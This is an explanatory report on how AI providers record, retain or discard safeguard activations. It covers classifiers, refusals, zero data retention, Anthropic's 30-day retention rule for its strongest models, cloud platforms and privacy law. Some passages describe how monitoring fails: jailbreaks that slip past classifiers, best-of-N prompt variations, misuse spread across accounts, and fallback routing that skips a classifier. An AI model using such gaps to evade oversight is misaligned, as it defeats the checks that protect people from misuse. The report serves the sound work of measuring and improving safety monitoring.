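# AI safeguard activations that leave no record, and what they do to industry-wide counts

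## What a demand on a safeguard is and how it gets recorded

A safeguard is anything that refuses, blocks, diverts or stops a harmful request or action by an AI system. Companies that offer large AI models train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Many also run a classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or responses for signs of harm, and they ban accounts that break their rules. Whenever a safeguard has to act, somebody may have been trying to do harm, so an industry-wide count of these occasions could serve as a safety indicator, much as refinery operators watch how often their emergency valves open. But many of these occasions leave no record to count.

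When a user asks a hosted model to write ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can extort money), the request is an attempt, meaning a harmful request or action, whether or not it meets a safeguard. A demand is one occasion that calls on a safeguard to act, as when the provider's classifier gives this prompt a high score and blocks it. Any trace of the block that the provider keeps, with or without the text of the prompt, is a demand record. The demand count is the number of demands recorded in a period, and the demand rate is that count divided by the amount of use, for instance per million requests. Coverage is the share of all attempts that enters the count. If people asked for ransomware 1,000 times in a month and 300 of those requests were counted, coverage would be 30 percent, though in practice nobody knows the total number of attempts.

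Attempts and demands do not match one to one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately tunes its cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which it calls a safety margin. An engineer who wants help patching a known vulnerability can therefore cause a demand without making an attempt. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, and widening the margin raises the demand count even if users behave exactly as before. OpenAI similarly tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that notice of an extra check does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

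### Where the idea comes from

The term "demand" comes from the process industries, such as refining and chemicals. A relief valve faces a demand when the pressure in a vessel passes a set point and the valve has to open. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) lists such demands as near misses in its 2022 guide to safety metrics, and it counts calls on a mechanical shutdown system "whether or not the device actually responds". Demands are worth counting because hazardous events become more frequent as demands do. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the formula for a single protective layer: the rate of hazardous events equals the demand rate times the probability that the system fails on demand. A system that fails once in 200 demands and faces two a year lets a hazard through about once a century. If demands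 rise to twenty a year, the same system fails about once a decade, and the demand rate shows that deterioration long before an accident does.

The process industries do not add up demands across companies. The American Petroleum Institute (API, 2026) sorts indicators into four tiers and considers only the top two, which cover actual releases, fires and injuries, suitable for public reporting. It places demands in Tier 3, for internal use, because they are too specific to each facility. In slides on the standard, API (2024) said that its annual survey does not collect them and that a statistically valid indicator requires a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data, a normalising factor and a fairly stable pool of reporting companies.

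A closer precedent comes from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a plant-by-plant table that includes unplanned scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation. Plants' rates can be compared because a scram means much the same thing at each one and operators know their hours exactly. The rate still needed a careful definition. In a pilot of a revised indicator (*RIS 00-021*, 2000), the NRC excluded shutdowns planned as part of a test and gave no value for a reactor that ran for under 2,400 hours in a year, because a single shutdown in so few hours would make the rate misleadingly high.

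AI has no equivalent yet, but calls for one are growing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that deploy AI to collect near misses and treat them as data on the health of the whole system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to work out how such reporting might run in the United States. The numbers are mostly missing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does not rank the hazards it identifies, because developers of the most advanced models do not publish operational frequency data. It suggests that regulators consider requiring regular disclosure.

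An industry-wide demand count would add up one figure from each provider, such as the number of demands on its safeguards in a quarter. Unless the providers agreed on what to include, the total would mix blocked prompts with refusals written by the model, requests diverted to a weaker model, and banned accounts. The opening of a refinery's relief valve and a reactor scram are physical events with a clear beginning, but what counts as one demand on an AI safeguard depends heavily on how the provider built its software.

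### From a blocked request to a published total

The ransomware request has to pass through six steps before it can appear in a total, and each step needs something different.

The safeguard first has to detect the demand, which requires access to the content only while the prompt or response passes through. AI differs most from the chemical plant at this step. If a relief valve sticks, a separate pressure gauge still shows that the vessel went over its limit. A classifier both detects the problem and responds to it, so when a user disguises the ransomware request well enough to get past it (a jailbreak), the log contains what looks like an ordinary question and answer. Only a second layer, such as the offline monitoring that Anthropic runs alongside its classifiers, can record that failure.

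Next, the provider's software writes an event, which needs no content beyond a label. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, the response to a blocked request carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, which would be "cyber" for ransomware. The category can also be empty. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a developer who monitors only error rates will miss the refusal, because the response technically counts as a success. If the classifier lets the request through but the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as plain text with no flag. The two outcomes look nearly the same to the user, but software can count the first from a single field, while a person or another classifier has to read the answer to recognise the second as a refusal.

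One request can also produce several recorded events, or none. Developers can have Anthropic's system retry a blocked request on up to three other models in turn. If all four models decline, one prompt produces four refusals. If one of the other models answers, the system stores that result for about an hour and tends to send later turns of the conversation straight to that model. Those turns skip the first model's classifier, however many times the user repeats the request. Even when the software works correctly, a count of refusals will therefore overcount the people asking for ransomware in some cases and undercount them in others.

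According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an ordinary business customer starts to receive errors when suspicious activity in its traffic passes a threshold, and OpenAI may then suspend access for a time. Other customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering, with stated exceptions. These customers can get the same error code for a single request, so a total of those errors would combine suspensions with individual blocks.

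Who can see the event is also a design choice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent some requests for help with building advanced AI models to a weaker model without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the company made these diversions visible after criticism in June 2026. Anthropic could always count these demands, but before the change a customer could not count the ones in its own traffic.

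The third step is to store the record for long enough to use it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes the prompts and responses of developers who use its API within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. An analyst in year three could therefore still count the ransomware request, but could no longer read it to find out whether it came from a criminal or from a student with a badly phrased question.

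Linking requests to the person who made them comes fourth. Fifty blocked requests might come from one person rewording the same prompt or from fifty different people, and only an account identifier can distinguish the two cases. A provider that sells access to other companies often knows only which company sent a request. OpenAI therefore asks its customers to attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that hides the person's name. If a customer has not done so, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation over one user's conduct. The identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's different programming interfaces, and no common identifier follows a person from one provider to another. If OpenAI blocks someone who then tries Anthropic, an industry total would count two demands with no sign that they came from the same person.

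The event then has to be checked. A second classifier can do part of this, but a person reads the text in hard cases, so checking is the step that depends most on stored content. OpenAI, for example, promises human review and warnings before it suspends an individual end user. Without checking, the safety margin means that the patching engineer and the extortionist each add one to the count. Appeals give a rough indication of how often the first decision was wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 398,000 appeals against bans and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026, or about one reversal for every ten appeals. Most banned users never appealed, so this is not an error rate for bans in general.

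The last step, totalling and publishing, needs no content or identifiers once the earlier steps are done, but it does need a stable definition and a measure of use to divide by. Anthropic's published figures show why. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the preceding six months (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the six months before that (August 2025 edition). The first rise is partly a matter of definition, because the earliest figure covered only violations of the company's usage policy, while the later two also covered violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The second rise, nearly eightfold, came with no such change in wording. It could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection, and outsiders cannot tell which without a measure of use. The totals also don't show how many requests Anthropic blocked,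 since a banned account may represent one ransomware prompt or thousands.

### Four situations behind a missing record

Readers cannot tell from a published total whether a demand never happened or happened and went unrecorded. Such gaps cover four quite different situations, and logging is impossible in only some of them, although people often describe them all as usage that "cannot be logged".

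In the first, no safeguard is present. Suppose a user downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, removes its trained refusals, and uses it on a private computer to ask for ransomware. The attempt is real, but no demand occurs because there is no safeguard to act. A demand record is therefore impossible, and the attempt itself can only be measured some other way. A milder version arises on hosted models. Through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approved security professionals use models with fewer blocking classifiers. A request to validate an exploit that would trigger a block for an ordinary user may go through for them, so the same words can cause a demand in one account and none in another. These users remain under other safeguards, including monitoring of stored data.

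In the second situation, a safeguard acts where no outsider can see it. If the user leaves the downloaded model's refusals in place, the model may well decline to write the ransomware. This is a demand on the safeguard, and the safeguard works, but the only trace is text on the user's screen. The computer could log the event, but nobody else could obtain the log without the owner's cooperation, and someone who wants ransomware has little reason to cooperate.

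In the third situation, which ZDR agreements create, the provider sees the demand and then discards the content. This is easily mistaken for the second case because the prompt is gone the next day in both, but here the request crossed the provider's own machines and a classifier scored it there. Nothing technical prevents the provider from counting the demand before it deletes the text. OpenAI's rules suggest that it keeps some running measure, since it can limit the access of a ZDR customer, or of a single user there, once suspicious activity reaches a threshold, and it could hardly apply a threshold without one. Once the text is gone, however, nobody can check whether the classifier was right, so any false alarms caused by the safety margin stay in the tally.

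In the fourth case, a full record exists, but someone other than the model's developer holds it. Many businesses reach AI models through a cloud company, and some want to keep the logs themselves. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, under an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. On one of Google's cloud services, customers in the verification programme have to switch on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. Whether the ransomware request reaches an industry total depends on contracts, the law and what the cloud company's systems support. For example, Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support it.

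## Zero data retention: what the provider sees and what it discards

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider's computers still process every prompt to answer it. Banks, hospitals and law firms want these agreements because they have to keep their clients' data from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic grant ZDR only to customers they approve, and each attaches exceptions to the agreement that determine how much of a blocked request remains to be counted later.

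### One request at OpenAI and at Anthropic

Suppose a bank employee types the ransomware request into an internal tool, which passes it to OpenAI under the bank's ZDR agreement. OpenAI's automated checks examine the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the checks that already run for ZDR customers judge each interaction separately. After the bank receives the answer or error message, OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the response in its abuse monitoring logs, where an ordinary customer's text can stay for up to 30 days. Some encrypted intermediate calculations may remain on the machine for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, but they can't be used for counting.

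OpenAI does not say outright whether it keeps the classifier's output after discarding the text. It says its logs hold customer content, such as prompts and responses, and metadata derived from that content, such as classifier outputs. ZDR excludes "customer content" from the logs, which, read literally, leaves the classifier outputs in. Two other facts also suggest that OpenAI keeps them. It applies an activity threshold to ZDR customers, and when it announced a new monitoring system in August 2026, it likened the signals it would receive, which give the type of activity, to those from its existing systems. So OpenAI can very probably count the bank's request, though it is less clear for how long. If the usual 30-day limit also applies to classifier outputs, OpenAI has to add up its totals at least once a month or lose them.

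OpenAI makes several exceptions. It keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. It may also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, Safety Retention, its staff may keep and read content that the classifiers mark as a potential violation, but only where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under another, Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted form, and nobody reads it unless the law requires that. Because OpenAI must give notice first, the prompts that raised its suspicion will normally be gone before it may store anything. Some features, such as file uploads and batch jobs, need storage to work and store data even for ZDR customers.

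If the bank uses Anthropic instead, the request takes much the same path until the last step. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store a ZDR customer's prompts or responses after returning the answer, except where the law requires it or its automated trust and safety systems have flagged the data. It may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat or session for up to two years. A ransomware prompt that sets off a classifier would very likely be flagged. If the bank sent the same prompt to both companies in December 2026, under agreements with the same name, it could be deleted from OpenAI's logs at once but stay on Anthropic's systems until December 2028. Anthropic does not say how often it keeps flagged data, or whether every blocked request counts as flagged.

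Anthropic tells ZDR customers that it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, but it gives no retention period specific to ZDR customers. The seven-year limit in its general terms covers the scores of flagged chats. Anthropic's older *Data input controls and audit* set the same period for scores across all products. Anthropic does not say how long it now keeps the scores of ZDR requests that it did not flag.

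A provider can therefore keep a bare count under ZDR. For each blocked request, it needs to store only the date, the customer, the model and a category such as "cyber", none of which contains the prompt. Anthropic gave a similar figure when it released Fable 5, saying that the classifiers would trigger in less than five percent of sessions, as iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported. A provider could calculate this percentage for its ZDR customers from two running totals.

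ZDR removes some demands from the count. The model's own refusals carry no flag, so nobody can count them unless an automated check labels them before the provider deletes the text. Successful jailbreaks are also lost. Because no classifier flagged them, Anthropic's two-year exception does not apply, and the provider deletes the text that would prove the safeguard failed along with the harmless traffic. The surviving records therefore show more of a safeguard's successes than of its failures, which is a problem for anyone using them as a safety indicator.

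### What a count loses without the text

The most serious loss concerns misuse that no single request reveals. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from a network administrator, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time may well pass both, in which case no safeguard acts and the demand count stays at zero. A system that analyzes the two together might flag the account, and the count would be one. So retention can change the number of demands as well as what an analyst knows about each.

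Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies storing text with the company's standard example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. ZDR probably does less damage here than in Houze's case, because if most of the variations set off the classifier, hundreds of flags from one account in an hour stand out even without the prompts. The provider still cannot find the variation that got through. If the attacker spreads the attempts over fifty accounts, each account shows a handful of flags with nothing to connect them.

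Duplicates are a more ordinary problem. Suppose the bank's line in the ZDR tally shows 300 blocked cyber requests in one day. Perhaps an employee's script kept rewording one prompt, a faulty tool kept resending a blocked prompt, or the bank's security team was testing its defences. Even with an end-user identifier, an analyst could not tell whether the requests were the same and would have no good way to group them into incidents.

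Checking for false alarms also depends on having the text. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets approved customers opt out of human review but warns that detection of potential abuse may be less accurate as a result. Neither company quantifies the difference. The error may also differ between customers. A security firm under ZDR that writes about malware all day will set off many false alarms, while a hospital may set off hardly any, so a correction to the count based on one customer's traffic may not fit another's.

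Recounting is the loss that people notice last, because it shows only when the provider changes its classifier. Say a classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.8. In July the provider lowers the threshold to 0.6, and the monthly count rises from 1,000 to 1,600. To find out whether misuse has grown, an analyst would apply the new threshold to June. That is a simple query if the provider kept the scores of all June's requests. If it kept only the scores of those it blocked, the prompts that scored between 0.6 and 0.8 are missing and the query fails. (Raising the threshold causes no such trouble, since every request that would still count is already in the records.)

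If the provider trains a new classifier instead of moving the threshold, the old scores cannot show how the new classifier would have scored June's prompts. The provider would need to run it on the prompts themselves. Under ZDR those are gone, except for any flagged text that Anthropic kept, and flagged text alone cannot show what the old classifier missed. The provider could avoid this problem by running both classifiers on the same live traffic for a few weeks, if it plans this before the switch.

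### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for what it calls Covered Models, because it had decided that its strongest models were too dangerous to run without stored text. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The list began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model for approved partners, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions of both on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

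The company's main reason was the one that Houze's example illustrates. It argued that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. It named state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as campaigns that show up only across many requests. It later added that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from businesses, which is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. This second reason is closer to customers' own interests, since a thief may be using the account of an honest bank that has ZDR.

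The rule affected only organisations that had ZDR, whether they bought Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on standard terms, whose data Anthropic already kept for a time. An organisation with ZDR could switch on retention for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and leave ZDR in force in the others. Without retention, requests to Fable 5 returned an error. To make the rule easier to accept, Anthropic promised that by default none of its staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read some of them, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers could not alter would record each access.

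Many customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated, and that anyone who wanted the new models could not opt out. The day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explained the worry that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, a rival could see Microsoft's confidential information during the investigation. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation also did not run its verified tests on Fable 5, because it would have had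 to expose its private test questions.

Companies that resell Claude inside their own products had to pass the choice on to their customers. GitHub (2026) offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant Copilot from the first day, but left it off by default for business customers and told administrators that enabling it meant accepting retention. The other Claude models in Copilot stayed under ZDR. Anthropic can search a month of Fable 5 traffic for patterns, which it cannot do for an older Claude model under ZDR, and each pattern it acts on adds a demand. Fable 5 could therefore show a higher demand rate in Copilot than an older model even if programmers used both in the same way.

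The early usage figures would be hard to interpret in any case. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A fall in demand for Fable 5 in June would therefore not be evidence of the retention rule's effect.

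In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to hurt its business if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI thus accepted Anthropic's claim that some misuse appears only across many interactions, but the two companies differed over whether the provider has to hold readable text to find it.

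Anthropic partly gave way on 1 September 2026, the day Axios published *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its plan for customer-controlled storage, alongside Fable 5.1. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The Stack stressed that monitoring remained compulsory. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready.

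Anthropic or the cloud company contacts eligible organisations directly about this temporary ZDR, though others can ask to be considered. Customers may use it only for their own internal business applications, but some products built on Claude may pass the option on to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. Its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so the demands that a single request sets off can still be counted. For some of the world's largest companies, Anthropic is giving up the month of stored text that it called essential in August. It has not published an estimate of what it failed to detect as a result.

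As of early December 2026, the 30-day requirement remains in force for all six Covered Models. According to its documentation, Anthropic does not allow the older form of ZDR, Legacy ZDR, for these models without its express authorisation, but eligible organisations can use ZDR under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The temporary offer also covers Fable 5.2, and on Amazon Bedrock it ends on 31 December 2026. An analyst who tracks Fable demands from month to month should expect a break in January, when some large customers move from monitoring of single requests to monitoring of stored traffic.

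### Who holds the record when a cloud company sells the model

Anthropic's rule applies on every platform, but which company holds the data depends on the platform. Anthropic processes the data itself when a customer uses Anthropic's API, Microsoft Foundry, or Claude Platform on AWS. Amazon processes it on Amazon Bedrock, which is also part of AWS. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. Two AWS customers can therefore send the same ransomware request to the same model and have their records held by different companies.

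According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and processes the retained prompts and outputs and does not share them with the companies that developed the models. It keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags for most OpenAI models, but keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and its own staff may review what the classifiers flag. Anthropic therefore cannot use the stored text to check a false alarm on Bedrock, and a published total for Claude could not reliably include safeguard activations on Bedrock unless AWS contributed data. AWS does not say whether it shares totals without the underlying text.

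Google's terms are less clear. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the models it designates as "Advanced AI", which include every version of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs, so a request that both sets of tools flag could appear in two companies' counts. Google tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, whereas Anthropic writes that retained data on Google's platform stays in Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data within that environment, but neither company gives that explanation.

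Google has a separate arrangement for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. It stores the logs inside the customer's environment and turns the text into "anonymized shingles", which are usually short overlapping fragments that let software recognise similar texts without comparing them in full. Google describes this arrangement as meeting ZDR standards because customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review of the logs, although the text exists for up to 30 days. OpenAI uses ZDR to mean that no log of the text exists.

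At Microsoft, who holds the records depends on who made the model. Microsoft holds them for OpenAI's models on Azure. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) told a customer that the company keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and that OpenAI has no access to them. Customers can get ZDR through what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, this is typically open only to large customers with a managed contract. According to another answer there, approval covers one Azure resource at a time, so a company may have ZDR for one application and not for another. For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic holds the data, and the customer sets retention for each Azure subscription.

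The table compares the main terms in late 2026, except that the 30-day figure for OpenAI models on Azure dates from 2025.

| Service and models | Who holds the record | Stored text | Limit | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | AWS | Flagged traffic only | 30 days | ZDR on request, if eligible |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS | All traffic | 30 days | Temporary ZDR to 31 December 2026, if eligible |
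| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Google | Prompts under investigation after a flag | 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | Google; Fable 5 data also shared with Anthropic, according to Google | All traffic | 30 days | ZDR for some models, if the developer approves |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | Microsoft | Prompts and outputs | 30 days | Modified abuse monitoring, on approval |
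| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Fable | Anthropic | All traffic | 30 days, longer if flagged | Temporary ZDR, if eligible |

AWS's store of flagged OpenAI traffic is close to a ready-made list of demands, and an outside reviewer could use it to estimate false alarms, but it contains nothing the classifier missed. The full logs for Fable would also allow a search for missed attempts, but only within 30 days and only by a company with permission to look.

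### How much traffic is under ZDR

The retention terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies don't give the share of traffic that falls under ZDR. The lists of large customers that Anthropic consulted suggest that the share is not trivial among banks and other regulated businesses. But these lists don't measure traffic, and the companies on them may not all have had ZDR.

Readers need to know what share of use comes from ZDR customers to judge how far to trust a total. Suppose a provider reports 100,000 safeguard activations for a quarter, excluding those customers. If they account for 10 percent of use and set off safeguards at the same rate as everyone else, the full figure is about 111,000. If they account for half, it is 200,000. When a provider does include them, the share indicates roughly how much of the total nobody can check against the text.

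The assumption of equal rates is doubtful too. Providers vet ZDR customers before approving them, which should keep out some criminals. But a large software company under ZDR may serve millions of end users whom the provider has never vetted, and stolen credentials let outsiders in. Providers could largely settle whether the rates differ by publishing the demand rate separately for ZDR and other customers, which would not require storing prompts.

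The share of requests under zero data retention (ZDR) would be a little awkward to measure, because one customer's requests can fall under different retention terms. OpenAI lets a customer choose ZDR for each project. Anthropic grants it to an organisation but excludes some features. For example, it retains data from batch jobs for 29 days and from code execution for up to 30. A provider would have to count requests by the terms that applied to each one, which its systems must already identify to determine what to delete.

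The gap probably varies by location. OpenAI customers who want their data stored in a region outside the United States must first get approval for special abuse-monitoring controls. In Japan, India, Australia and several other places, they need either ZDR or OpenAI's version of modified abuse monitoring, which also keeps most customer content out of the abuse logs. For these customers, OpenAI may have many classifier results but almost no text to check them against. If false alarms are more common in some languages than in others, it may be impossible for anyone to review the traffic that would show this.

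## Legal limits on keeping prompts, and legal duties to monitor

Privacy law is another reason prompts disappear, and it protects ordinary customers as well as those with a ZDR agreement. The main statute in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A prompt stored with an account number almost always qualifies. But other laws require AI companies to keep logs or report what they find. None of the main ones requires companies to count the harmful requests their safeguards block, although three US states require chatbot operators to count something similar.

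### What privacy law restricts at each step

The GDPR allows companies to keep prompt logs under certain conditions. If somebody in Germany types the ransomware request into a consumer chatbot, the provider needs a legal basis even to scan the prompt. For abuse prevention, companies commonly rely on their "legitimate interests", which they have to weigh against the user's rights. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collected prompts to stop abuse may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose such as advertising. Counting is easier to defend, because the GDPR treats statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the company takes precautions, such as replacing names with codes.

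When the software records the event with an identifier, data minimisation limits the company to recording what its purpose requires. A quarterly count needs only a few labels, so a company could hardly justify keeping the whole prompt for it. A company trying to catch someone who spreads the preparations for a break-in over several conversations can argue that it needs both the text and the account identifier. Anthropic defends its 30-day rule on security grounds of this kind. A provider that kept prompts only to improve an industry statistic would have a much weaker case.

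The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, but it sets no number of days. The retention periods in Anthropic's terms (30 days, two years and seven years) are therefore largely the company's own judgement, and a regulator could in principle find any of them too long.

Rules on the confidentiality of communications apply earlier, when the safeguard reads the message. With some exceptions, the EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting their communications without the users' consent. The directive is meant for telephone and messaging services, and it is doubtful whether it covers a person typing to a chatbot, because no other person is in the conversation. It matters more when an AI feature in a messaging app summarises messages that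 other people wrote. Those people may never have agreed to let a classifier read their messages, so the scan can be a problem even if the company stores nothing.

Professional secrecy causes the most trouble when a person at the provider wants to read the text to check a flag. German criminal law punishes doctors and lawyers who disclose a client's secrets. Since 2017 it has let them share those secrets with outside service providers they have bound to secrecy, as far as the service requires. A law firm can therefore probably send a client's file to an AI provider under the right contract. The firm would find it harder to justify letting the provider's reviewers read the file to check whether a cyber flag was a false alarm.

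HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not force a provider to discard prompts. Anthropic offers hospitals a HIPAA arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion, and tells customers who handle patient data that they don't need ZDR as well. The same exception for flagged conversations applies under this arrangement as under ZDR. When a hospital insists on ZDR, the missing text usually results more from the hospital's own choice about risk than from the statute. European law is stricter, since the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies.

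### When a total can still identify someone

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information. If a provider publishes that it blocked 41,000 cyber requests in March, no reader can learn anything about a particular user from that figure. The provider still needs a legal basis for computing the figure from its account logs, because doing so involves processing personal data. It can then keep and publish the total indefinitely.

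Removing names is not always enough to make a total anonymous. Suppose the provider breaks down its figures by country, industry and type of harm, and the table shows one biological-weapons request from a hospital in Luxembourg. The hospital's staff might well work out which colleague made it. Subtracting one total from another can also identify a customer. If one table shows 512 blocked requests in Luxembourg and another shows 511 without ZDR customers, a ZDR customer made exactly one, and the country may have only one such customer.

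Statistical agencies deal with this by withholding small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not release patient counts from 1 to 10, and data users must also hide enough other figures that no one can work out the missing one by subtraction. An AI provider could adopt the same rule for cyber requests and lose little information, because those requests are common. Requests about biological weapons are much rarer, so the rule would remove many of the figures that safety researchers most want. Combining those figures by year or worldwide would preserve the total but hide when and where it rose.

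### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

Litigants also seek stored prompts as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep chat outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order even covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

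According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who had no ZDR agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also had no effect on ZDR traffic, because OpenAI had never stored it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The judge confirmed this on 9 October, after OpenAI and the news organisations reached an agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported exceptions to the change. OpenAI continued to store a limited set of data dating from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and agreed to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts. The set probably starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30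 days to erase a deleted chat, so in mid-May it still held chats that users had deleted in mid-April.

As of October 2025, OpenAI had not given this set to anyone. In January 2026, in a separate dispute over older logs in the same litigation, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details.

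For more than four months, a consumer who deleted a chat could not count on OpenAI erasing it, while a bank with ZDR was unaffected. This gives customers a strong reason to ask for ZDR and providers a reason to store less.

The extra storage did not help safety monitoring or increase the coverage of any demand count. OpenAI kept the preserved chats under a legal hold, which allowed only a small legal and security team to use them, and only to meet legal obligations. The company's analysts could not have used them to check old false alarms or run a new classifier over the summer's traffic.

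### Services whose operators cannot read requests

Some companies avoid this exposure by building AI services whose requests they cannot read. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple says that the server deletes each request after returning the answer, and that its administrators cannot read the request in the meantime. The device checks the server's software before it sends anything. Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to run AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, on WhatsApp chats. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones.

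All three companies can still record some data, since they need to know when their data centres fail. Apple says that only logs and metrics it has specified in advance and reviewed can leave a server. Meta describes a filter that lets out approved log lines, such as error messages. Google describes a protected analytics system that produces aggregate figures. A count of blocked cyber requests could pass through any of these channels, but the company would have to build the counter before the requests arrived because, as under ZDR, it could not count them afterwards.

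These services also make it hard to link requests to a person. Apple sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple, and the phone proves that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. Google and Meta use similar arrangements. The operator therefore cannot tell one persistent user from many, or identify whom to restrict when traffic looks suspicious.

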